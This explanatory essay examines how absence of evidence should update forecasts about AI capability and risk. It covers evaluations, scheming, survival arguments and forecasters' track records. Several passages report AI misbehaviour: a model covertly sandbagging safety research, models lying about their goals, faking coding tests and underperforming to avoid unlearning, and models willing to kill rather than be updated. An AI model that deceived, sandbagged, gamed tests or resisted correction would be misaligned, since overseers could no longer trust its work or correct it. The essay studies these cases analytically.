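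How high a bound on a model's capability must be depends on whose use of the model it is meant to cover. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, testers only need to get more out of a model than attackers could. Testers can have advantages here, such as fine-tuning or access to a version without safety training, but they lose them if the model's weights (the numbers that define it) are published or stolen. For an AI system acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart argue that matching human attackers is not enough, because the system might use its abilities better than any tester can. A test that finds no dangerous capability can therefore be good evidence about what amateur hackers could do with the model, but poor evidence about what a hostile state or an autonomous system could do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) likewise treats a developer's own evaluation as a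 lower bound, and holds that elicitation can put an upper limit on the estimated risk only under strong assumptions.

### Models that underperform

A model may also perform below its ability because of a task's content or purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is deliberate. It need not involve scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a system's developers do not share. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% in matching tasks framed as capabilities research, and that the model did not disclose that it was doing worse. Some models also show signs of recognising tests.

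Running more tests does not solve this problem, because the same cause can make all of them miss a capability. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is under test, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal. Suppose each of five independent tests would detect a real ability 90% of the time. If none of them finds it, the odds that the model has it fall to one hundred-thousandth of what they were. But if there is a 10% chance that a model with the ability would underperform on every test, the odds fall only to about a tenth, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would hardly lower them further.

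The password experiments suggest that fine-tuning is a partial remedy. But *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals. That study used only ten specially prepared models and one team of testers, too few to estimate how often such methods work. Barnett and Thiergart add that fine-tuning needs examples of good performance, which people cannot supply for abilities that exceed their own.

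### How the causes combine

Testers will see a real ability only if several things go right, and d is the product of their probabilities. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each assumes that everything above it has gone right.

| What has to go right | Probability | d so far | If a real ability is missed, chance that this is why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tests for the ability | 0.80 | 0.80 | 39% |
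| The prompts and tools are good enough | 0.90 | 0.72 | 16% |
| The model gets enough computation | 0.80 | 0.58 | 28% |
| The ability needs no fine-tuning that testers left out | 0.90 | 0.52 | 11% |
| The model performs as well as it can | 0.95 | 0.49 | 5% |

Each probability looks reassuring, but together they give a d of only 0.49. If there are no false positives, a null result lowers a 50% belief in the ability to 34%. With a d of 0.95, it would lower it to 5%. The last column suggests where more work would help most. If the testers made sure to cover the ability and allow enough computation, d would rise to 0.77, and a null result would lower the belief to 19%.

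None of these causes should make a forecaster more confident that a hidden ability exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the limits of testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a hidden dangerous capability. A forecaster who blames a null result on weak prompting or a small budget can keep most of her confidence for now. But her explanation implies that better prompting or a larger budget would probably reveal the ability, so if testers provide them and still find nothing, she should become less confident.

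## What if the forecast itself predicts that nothing will be seen?

In 1942, Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was ominous, because he expected an attack timed like the one on Pearl Harbor. "I believe we are just being lulled into a false sense of security", he said. As Yudkowsky argued in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, the lack of sabotage should have made Warren less suspicious, because it was even more likely if there was no fifth column.

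Warren was partly right. Suppose there are 100 equally likely cases. In 80 there is no fifth column, in 10 there is one that strikes whenever it can, and in 10 there is one that waits for a single coordinated attack. By February the impatient group would have struck in 8 of its 10 cases. The absence of sabotage rules out those 8 cases and leaves 92, so the probability of a fifth column falls from 20% to 13% (12 of 92). But the probability that a fifth column, if there is one, is waiting rises from 50% to 83% (10 of 12). Warren could fairly conclude that any saboteurs were probably waiting, but he was wrong to treat the absence of sabotage as evidence that saboteurs existed.

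The odds of a waiting fifth column against none at all were 10 to 80 before the quiet months and are the same afterwards. Neither hypothesis predicts sabotage before the appointed day, so d and f are both zero and the quiet doesn't favor either one. Someone who believes in the waiting group must have other grounds, such as an informer or intercepted orders, and can still believe in it as strongly as those grounds allow. She also has to accept that the waiting group was initially only half as probable as a fifth column of either kind.

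Some forecasts about AI, like the hypothesis of a waiting fifth column, predict that nothing will be seen at first. A scheming AI, meaning one with hidden aims, would have a reason to behave well while people could still retrain it or switch it off.

### The fund that always pays

Yudkowsky's parable *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this. The spokesperson for an investment fund, Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated, points out that investors have received 144% of their money after two years, a gain of 20% a year. He says that expecting the same return for the next investors is empirical, while expecting anything else is theoretical. A character called the Epistemologist answers that both predictions need a theory to get from past payments to future ones. Both an honest fund and a fraud would have paid the early investors, though the fraud would have used new deposits to do it,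 because satisfied customers attract more money.

Since both theories explain the payments, the Epistemologist considers what else people know. Earning a reliable 20% every year is extremely hard, while paying back small sums to attract larger ones takes only ordinary dishonesty. An investor could reach the same conclusion from observation alone, by looking at how other funds with such returns turned out.

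The spokesperson then complains that the fraud theory is unfalsifiable, because the Epistemologist will not say whether the fund will collapse within two years. The Epistemologist compares this to a coin that one person thinks is fair and another thinks always lands heads. A single toss can refute only the second theory, but that is no reason to believe the second theory.

However, the riskier theory also gains more when its prediction comes true. Each head doubles the odds that the coin always lands heads rather than being fair. Similarly, if a fraud has a 50% chance of collapsing in any two-year period and an honest fund never collapses, each period of full payment halves the odds of fraud. An investor who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of fraud should be at about 12 to 1 after six years, which is still a 93% probability of fraud. The payments count in the fund's favour, but not enough to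 overcome her initial suspicion.

Yudkowsky applies the parable to AI by imagining a series of stages, which he describes as a vast oversimplification.

| Stage | What the AI is like | What people would see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too limited to consider harming humanity | Compliance |
| 2 | Considers it, with no deep drive behind the idea | Wild talk, until developers train it away |
| 3 | Has more coherent goals but cannot reliably hide them | Hostile statements, which developers also train away |
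| 4 | Knows what its developers want to see | Good behaviour |
| 5 | Expects to win if it acts | An attack |

An AI at stage 4 behaves like a safe one, so good behaviour is no evidence of whether an AI is safe or at stage 4. The middle stages should produce observable signs. Yudkowsky's example for stage 2 is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in 2023. He already knew about Sydney when he described the stages, so its fit with stage 2 is only weak evidence for the theory. He also argues that once companies train models not to talk as Sydney did, people can no longer trust what later models appear to be thinking.

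The spokesperson's argument is easy to refute. One later reviewer of the essay looked for people who had argued in 2024 that AI would be safe because it had not killed anyone yet, and found none, though another thought the argument had been common. Better critics accept that a theory can connect present behaviour to later danger, but ask what evidence supports this particular theory.

### Cookies at the office

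Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise this question about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who wrote with Thiergart about evaluations.) The three agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. But they argue that the book's predictions are credible only if they follow from a theory supported by evidence. They call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has testable consequences only for future superintelligent systems.

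Barnett and colleagues add that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never appeared in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They think the theory would most naturally predict such plots. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour reveals little about a model's motives, because developers train models to behave that way and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning would make anyone a suspect. A coworker who brings home-made cookies might be generous or planning to poison the office, and one could even argue that most possible goals behind sharing cookies are not generous. They argue that nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

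The cookies and the fund illustrate the same logic with different priors. If one in ten million people who bring cookies is a poisoner, and poisoners and generous people bring equally tempting ones, seeing the cookies leaves the chance that the person is a poisoner at one in ten million. With the fund, suspicion was justified from the start, and the payments did little to reduce it. In both cases the prior comes from experience, since people have eaten their colleagues' baking countless times and investigators have exposed many frauds. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems more capable than people, so neither analogy determines what prior to use for them.

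People in this dispute tend to mix up three questions: how probable the theory was before anyone saw today's models, what it implied about them, and whether anyone can test parts of it now.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on evolution for the prior. The page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* in the book's online supplement points out that prehistoric humans were quite good at passing on their genes, which is what evolution had selected them for. Their descendants nevertheless invented birth control. Training might likewise produce an AI whose drives match its developers' wishes only under familiar conditions.

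Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could shape people only through the genome, which contains far less information than the brain and none of what a person learns in her lifetime. Gradient descent, the standard method of training AI models, adjusts all of a model's internal numbers directly. They compare gradient descent to upbringing, and say that a child raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. A forum user, S.K., counters in *Mechanize Work’s essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that upbringing often fails, for instance at preventing extramarital sex.

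The difference in method weakens evolution as a guide to AI, but it does not make upbringing a good guide, since children start with human instincts. Counting goals does not give a prior either, though Yudkowsky and Soares rely on such a count when they argue that most goals compatible with friendly role-playing would end badly. The count would matter only if training were about as likely to produce one such goal as another, and the two sides disagree about how training selects among goals.

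Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing can be checked for what their theory implied about today's models. Barnett and colleagues say that the two wrote about these dangers long before language models existed, but neither foresaw such models nor predicted that systems with their abilities would be easy to make friendly. When such systems appeared, the two said that their theory had always allowed for them. If they had earlier given models that are easy to make friendly a probability of 30%, and a more optimistic rival had given 90%, the arrival of such models should have cut the odds of their view against the rival's to a third of what they had been. Later adopting a version of the theory that fits would not undo that loss. But Barnett and colleagues quote no earlier forecast that today's models contradict, so it is hard to say how large the loss should have been.

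Some worrying behaviour has been observed, however. *Will there be warning shots?*, another page in the supplement, describes people arguing around 2010 that the world would take notice if anyone saw an AI lie to its creators or try to escape. Both have since happened, and the response was "a collective shrug". The page notes that the escape attempts were rare, took place in contrived laboratory scenarios and may have been role-play. Even so, someone who expected never to see such behaviour in systems this limited should have become more worried.

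### Can anyone test the theory now?

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that wants to help would look the same in ordinary use as one with stranger drives that usually happen to make it helpful, so they look at unusual conditions. They report that an early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-propagating malware. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine of ten models were willing to kill a person rather than undergo an update, or at least acted as if they were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often faked tests on hard coding problems. They say that a theory of "alien drives" predicts this behavior, and that it fits badly with the view that making AI nice is easy.

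Barnett and colleagues answer that everything on the full list these examples come from is a rare and recognisably human failing, so the evidence favours human-like drives over alien ones. That reply makes it harder for them to call the theory unfalsifiable, because if present behaviour can count against alien drives, the theory has consequences that people can observe today. Human-like drives would not be entirely reassuring. S.K. points out that if AI had them, making it safe might be as hard as preventing the Germans from embracing Nazism.

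S.K. argues that nobody has caught an AI plotting because no existing model can survive without human help or take over the world, so it would gain nothing by trying. On this view, the theory doesn't predict such plots yet, so their absence doesn't count for or against it. Barnett and colleagues expect that to change gradually. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but could not conquer the world. They expect systems of intermediate strength to be able to resist control only in some circumstances, so people could observe the problems and correct them.

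The absence of incidents is neutral evidence throughout that period only if every scheming AI judges its chances correctly. Suppose each generation of scheming AIs had a 20% chance of giving itself away by acting too early. Five generations without an incident would then cut the odds of scheming to about a third of what they were (0.8⁵). Forecasters should therefore become less worried as time passes without an incident, unless they have a reason to think the systems would make no such mistakes.

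A false alarm would be possible too. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, also in the supplement, says that nobody can tell how far worrying behaviour in experiments comes from role-play. It adds that current models sometimes mistake tests for reality, but that later ones may recognise a test and stop misbehaving where people can see it. Each new generation would then produce fewer bad results, just as it would if safety training were working. Testers could distinguish the two by comparing how models behave when they seem to believe they are being tested and when they don't. If training has worked, models should behave about equally well in both cases.

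Some warning signs have appeared since Barnett and colleagues described the lack of them in November 2025. OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face's systems, and GPT-6 Astra has covertly done worse work on safety research. Neither case shows a plan to take over the world, but both make it harder to argue from a general record of good behaviour.

### From 25% to 15%

Some researchers have estimated the probability of scheming, which makes it easier to see how an observation changed their belief. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a 25% probability that standard training methods would produce scheming in AI systems that have goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme. His main reason is that if doing well in training is a good way to gain power later, systems with a very wide range of goals would have a motive to do well. In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt also estimated about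 25% for the first AI systems able to replace top human experts.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* puts the chance of scheming at about 15% for the first AI systems able to make AI safety research ten times faster, allowing for precautions that developers might take. Its author would have guessed about 25% in 2022. The main evidence for the lower figure comes from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which write out their working on a "scratchpad" before they answer. Their scratchpads from ordinary training contain no trace of scheming. The author might once have expected these models to scheme, because they know a great deal about how AI training works, can plan over many steps, and sometimes exploit flaws in the way they earn rewards.

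The absence of scheming in the scratchpad is more informative than a chatbot's politeness. DeepSeek did not train the scratchpad of one version, R1-Zero, to look harmless, so a scheming model of that kind would have had less reason to leave its plans out. This partly addresses Yudkowsky's worry that companies train the evidence away.

A fall from 25% to 15% multiplies the odds by 0.53, taking them from 1 to 3 down to 3 to 17. If the missing traces accounted for the whole change and there were no false signs, d would be 47%, so the author would be giving traces a roughly even chance of appearing in today's scratchpads if the later systems were going to scheme. But the change also reflects new explanations for the absence of traces, and some evidence that favored a higher probability.

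One explanation is that models first learn from human writing, and people who work hard at a mathematics problem are rarely using it as cover for a plot. Reasoning that stays close to the human pattern is therefore likely to be benign. Another is that the same internal numbers produce both the model's short answers and its long reasoning, so a pleasant manner in one tends to carry over to the other. The author also argues that training rewards mostly teach a model techniques for particular problems and very little about why it should try hard, which leaves little room for training to push it towards scheming.

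Carlsmith had considered a different explanation, that training might remove scheming because the extra reasoning uses computation that could go into the task. The author doubts that this matters for a model like R1 and proposes an experiment in which researchers would start a model off with a short passage of scheming on its scratchpad, then train it about as much as R1-Zero. The author gives a 75% probability that the scheming would survive. If it does, wasted computation is unlikely to be the reason R1's scratchpads show no scheming.

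The essay makes five more predictions of this sort. In one, it gives a 70% probability that three older models will be able to follow the gist of at least 99% of the scratchpads of ordinary models trained in 2025 and 2026. If newer models developed a private language instead, a clean scratchpad would be much weaker evidence. Because the author made these predictions before knowing the results, other people can use them to judge the reasons behind the 15% figure, which nobody can yet check directly.

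A critic in the comments, who had worked on a study of OpenAI models, objected that one of those models reasoned at great length about how to earn its reward. The author replied that the study's test prompts had pointed the model towards such behaviour, and narrowed the essay's claim to "regular training environments". The author had also been somewhat reassured by not having heard of scheming in OpenAI's ordinary training, but the critic answered that the study made no claims about that training. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's researchers had looked for scheming there and found none, so the lack of reports was weak evidence that it was absent.

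The critic also suggested that R1's scratchpads were clean because developers had not yet trained models much on long tasks, so the models had no long-term goals to hide. If that is right, R1's clean scratchpads are weak evidence about later models that do get such training.

Evidence for scheming has accumulated too. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that several models deliberately underperformed to avoid "unlearning", training that removes a skill, although the testers had given them no goal to protect. The essay counts such results among the biggest reasons to expect scheming, but still considers them a fairly small one, because the tests made deception an obvious option. Someone who becomes more worried after such a result has to become less worried when a similar test finds nothing, and the essay criticises people concerned about AI risk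 for paying too little attention to good surprises.

The essay's optimism does not cover AI systems vastly more capable than people. Its author still calls 15% high and supports a ban on developing superintelligence.

### Firing squads and survival

Seeing nothing may also be neutral evidence because of the method of observation. Sober discusses an example, which he credits to the physicist Arthur Eddington, of a fishing net with holes so wide that small fish pass through. The net catches no small fish whether or not the lake contains any. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes could not have reached the observer. Using a finer net would avoid it.

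People sometimes make a similar argument about human extinction. Nobody could observe that humanity had died out, so anyone who checks will find that it has survived. Survival would then be no evidence of how great the danger has been, and the fact that AI has not killed everyone would be no evidence that AI is safe.

An example from the philosopher John Leslie shows what is wrong with this reasoning. Twelve expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. He could not have observed his own death, but his survival is still evidence about what they intended, because death was possible and far more likely if they meant to kill him. If each marksman misses by accident one time in ten, all twelve will do so once in a trillion executions. Suppose a million prisoners face squads that mean to kill and another million face squads that mean to miss. Practically all the survivors will come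 from the second group, so a survivor who knows this should conclude that his squad probably meant to miss.

The same reasoning applies to whole worlds. Of 1,000 worlds with a 20% risk of extinction each century, about 12 would survive twenty centuries, compared with about 980 of 1,000 worlds with a 0.1% risk. If both kinds are equally common, someone who knows only that her world has survived that long should be about 99% sure it is one of the safer ones.

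The argument from the firing squad is weaker when the danger came before there were any observers. The prisoner existed before the shots and could have estimated the odds of each outcome, but if an asteroid had wiped out our ancestors three million years ago, no human would ever have existed to estimate anything. Philosophers disagree about whether a person may treat her own existence as evidence here. If she may not, a geological record with few major impacts could make asteroids look safer than they are, a problem some researchers call an anthropic shadow.

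Almost everyone arguing about the danger of AI was alive before today's systems existed, so they are in the prisoner's position and their survival does count as evidence. But it counts for little against a forecast that already made survival likely. A forecaster who gave a 2% chance that AI would have killed everyone by now has to multiply the odds of her view by only 0.98. Someone who thought only a future superintelligence could do it has nothing to revise.

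The absence of smaller disasters is better evidence, because people would survive to report them. If a theory implies an average of one serious but survivable accident by now, and such accidents happen independently, the chance of having seen none is about 37%. Seeing none would then reduce the theory's odds, relative to a rival that predicts no accidents, to 37% of what they were. This reasoning works well for theories in which AI causes harm through malfunction, but less well for Yudkowsky's later stages, in which the AI avoids revealing itself through small failures.

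A run of safe outcomes can also mislead if the danger grows with each one. Yudkowsky's parable mentions a turkey that is fed every day until it is slaughtered for Thanksgiving. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the real example of OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. Every successful dive was evidence that the hull had been strong enough that day, but the pressure could also weaken it for the next. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the company's sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate treated this as an emergency, and the next few deep dives went well. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard.

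Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to argue that a warning is of little use without a theory of what it means. The story also shows that people may report no warning signs even after their instruments have recorded one. In 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, refused to authorise tests with people aboard until someone scanned the hull for flaws, and the company fired him. A scan could have revealed damage that a successful dive would not.

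## How have inferences from absence fared in AI forecasting?

Critics and forecasters have long drawn conclusions from what AI could not do, and some of those conclusions can now be checked. Most published forecasts test this reasoning only indirectly because they give a number without the argument behind it. If a forecast proved too low, the forecaster may have read too much into AI's failures at the time or misjudged how much companies would spend.

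### What people expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress that year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers. Most worked or studied in AI, usually with five years' experience or less, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. In five of the questions, participants predicted the best score on a benchmark by the end of the year.

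| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench scores run from 0 for the starting code to 1 for the level of human experts. OpenAI's o3 model soon raised two of the starting scores, to 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.

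The respondents did not take low scores as a sign of slow progress, and their FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right. Their largest error was on Cybench, where they underestimated the score by 20 percentage points. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on a few dozen people's explanations of their forecasts. Some respondents remarked that the tasks looked hard instead of extending the existing trend, which comes close to inferring future failure from present failure. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. In effect, they set the detection probability d too low. High scores were published anyway, so a year without published high scores on Cybench would have been stronger evidence of low capability than these respondents supposed.

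People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. Someone can predict that scores will rise fast and still doubt that the rise brings such machines much closer, so neither accurate predictions nor the 2025 scores themselves are strong evidence for either group's view.

The respondents did worse at forecasting AI's wider effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

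### Too slow about benchmarks and mathematics

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

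| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most members of a forecasting panel | AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
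| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath. He had expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, but it came close to that level more than three years early. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%, even though it looks trivial. The early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were easy to misread in the same way.

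Todd's forecast for famous mathematics problems is closer to a true inference from absence. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, which models could already do, and having new insights, which they had not shown. If another forecaster had given a 50% chance, AI solving such a problem by then should multiply the odds favoring that forecaster's view over Todd's by about seven.

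Todd selected the forecasts he reviewed, and many of them concern benchmarks. He adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because their tasks are tidy enough for a computer to mark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports this. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On METR's benchmark, models had already passed an 80% success rate on tasks of about three hours in April. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, but someone who expected the benchmark figure to hold inside a company would have overestimated the agents.

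### Wrong about biology in both directions

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when an AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most expected this to happen after 2030. The institute then made the comparison with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team in April 2025.

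AI therefore had the ability by the time somebody tested for it, but probably not when the experts answered, since the institute dates the achievement to the months after the survey. The experts had predicted that a skill only months away would take at least five years, rather than overlooking one that already existed. Before the comparison with human teams, an observer could truthfully have said that nobody had seen an AI match them, but this would have been poor evidence that no AI could.

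The same experts had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at a median of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI matched the top team. Yet when the institute surveyed a different group after August 2025, the median for a similar disaster in 2028 was again 0.3%. The groups and questions differed, so these figures don't prove inconsistency. An AI passing a written test may also seem more alarming in advance than once it has happened.

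That later survey concerned the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and the forecasters erred in the opposite direction by predicting too much success. In the trial, 5.2% of novices with AI finished the core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that superforecasters expected 16% to succeed and virologists expected 40%. The virologists also expected 30% of the novices without AI to succeed, against an actual 6.6%, so part of their error came from underestimating how hard the work is for a beginner.

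After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial had found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, the respondents gave a median estimate of 0.7%. The fall after the actual result and the rise in the hypothetical case fit Yudkowsky's rule about expected evidence.

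### The missing intelligence explosion, a year later

In November 2025, El Louadi argued that the lack of self-improving AI should make people sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and he cited more than the passage of sixty years. He wrote that attempts at self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, that human researchers had conceived every major advance in AI system design since 2023, and that performance had followed a smooth curve, with no bend to suggest that AI was speeding up its own development. He acknowledged that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration, but advised scholars to give near-term catastrophe a low probability until "concrete, replicable evidence" appeared.

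According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In over 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

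Anthropic based these percentages on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records and sorted into a hierarchy of 542 categories, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had automated it. If the grading model overrates the work of other Claude models, the percentages will be too high. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators will verify such figures. Claude's share of the work also doesn't show how fast research is progressing, since Claude might lead many tasks that were never holding anything up. METR did estimate speed, and concluded that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards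 Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of that estimate as 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

Google DeepMind's evidence is less clear. In October its safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon found no significant overall acceleration of research, according to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's working code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's input. The report relied on a survey of 12 senior staff and an internal index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 a month afterward, a 30% faster rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is therefore consistent with no acceleration, or with a useful acceleration that a few months of data could not confirm.

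*Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the recent leap in the company's models to AI that helps build its successors. New models had come out since October, so AI's role may have changed. But Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had made a similar claim in the same week as the safety report, which suggests that the executives' claims differ from the report partly because of who was speaking and why. An executive promoting new products has reason to stress momentum. Because the report gives measurements and there are no comparable ones from November, it deserves more weight on the period it covers.

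This evidence undermines El Louadi's advice more than his observations. Suppose that in 2025 someone compared the view that AI would take over much of AI research within a few years with the view that it would not for decades. If clear signs by November 2025 had a 10% chance under the first view and no chance under the second, their absence lowered the odds of the first view to 90% of what they had been. If a rise like Anthropic's in 2026 was also three times as likely under the first view as under the second, the odds then climbed to 2.7 times their original value. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how soon one predicted sign can outweigh a long absence that was only weak evidence.

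However, a rise from 1% to 26% does not confirm an intelligence explosion, because the same rise would occur if AI took over more and more of the work while each further improvement got harder to find. No one has yet reported the sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement that El Louadi said was missing. His point about where new ideas come from has also held up in one test. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The test covered only one technique, but a model that had taken over research entirely should have come closer. None of these figures is evidence about whether a self-improving AI would be lethal, which was the last step in the argument El Louadi attacked.

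### Driverless cars and radiologists

In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened on time. A million driverless taxis would have been impossible to miss, so d was practically 1, and their absence at the end of 2020 refuted the second forecast.

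The misses were also evidence about Musk's reliability as a forecaster. Suppose an observer had been unsure whether 90% or 10% of his dated promises come true. Two misses in a row would divide the odds of 90% against 10% by 81, or by less if the same technical obstacle caused both. The observer would have been right to discount his next date heavily.

She would have been wrong to conclude that cars would never drive themselves. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) reports that in 2025 Waymo tripled its weekly rides, began driverless operations in several new cities and started using freeways. Tesla launched robotaxi services in Austin and San Francisco that year, though Musk had predicted a million robotaxis by 2020.

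Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2021, hospitals still depended on radiologists and were still training new ones. By then his advice was clearly wrong, and following it would have worsened the shortage of radiologists.

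In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists' continued employment is weaker evidence against this narrower claim, because they also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and a hospital may need a doctor to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. An AI could beat them at reading certain scans without replacing them. But the conclusion about training that Hinton drew from his forecast required AI to replace radiologists, not merely outscore them on images.

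In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania makes a similar distinction for AI as a whole. He thinks people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right, and asks why economic growth and job losses have not followed. The absence of these effects counts mainly against people who expected them by now.

### Why a list of hits or misses proves little

The website Intelligibberish, in *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), tallied a handful of predictions by prominent technology executives and found three clear failures and no unqualified success. Seven months later, Todd thought company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Both could be accurate, because they chose different predictions and treated lateness differently. An event that came a year after its deadline would be a failure in Intelligibberish's tally but only a modest error in Todd's assessment.

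A hand-picked list of predictions is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, even if every entry is correct. The annual State of AI Report lists all 69 predictions its team made from 2018 to 2025 and grades them as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. An admirer could publish ten of the hits, and a critic ten of the misses. A much worse forecaster, right only 20% of the time, would still have about 14 hits in 69 attempts, enough to fill the admirer's list. Since a good or bad forecaster could have produced that list, it should hardly change anyone's opinion of her. The full record is stronger evidence, because 33 hits are far more likely from a forecaster who is right half the time than from one who is right 20% of the time.

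Even a full count doesn't show how difficult the predictions were. A success rate of 48% is impressive if the predicted events were unlikely and poor if they were nearly certain, so forecasters also need to state probabilities. These are often graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

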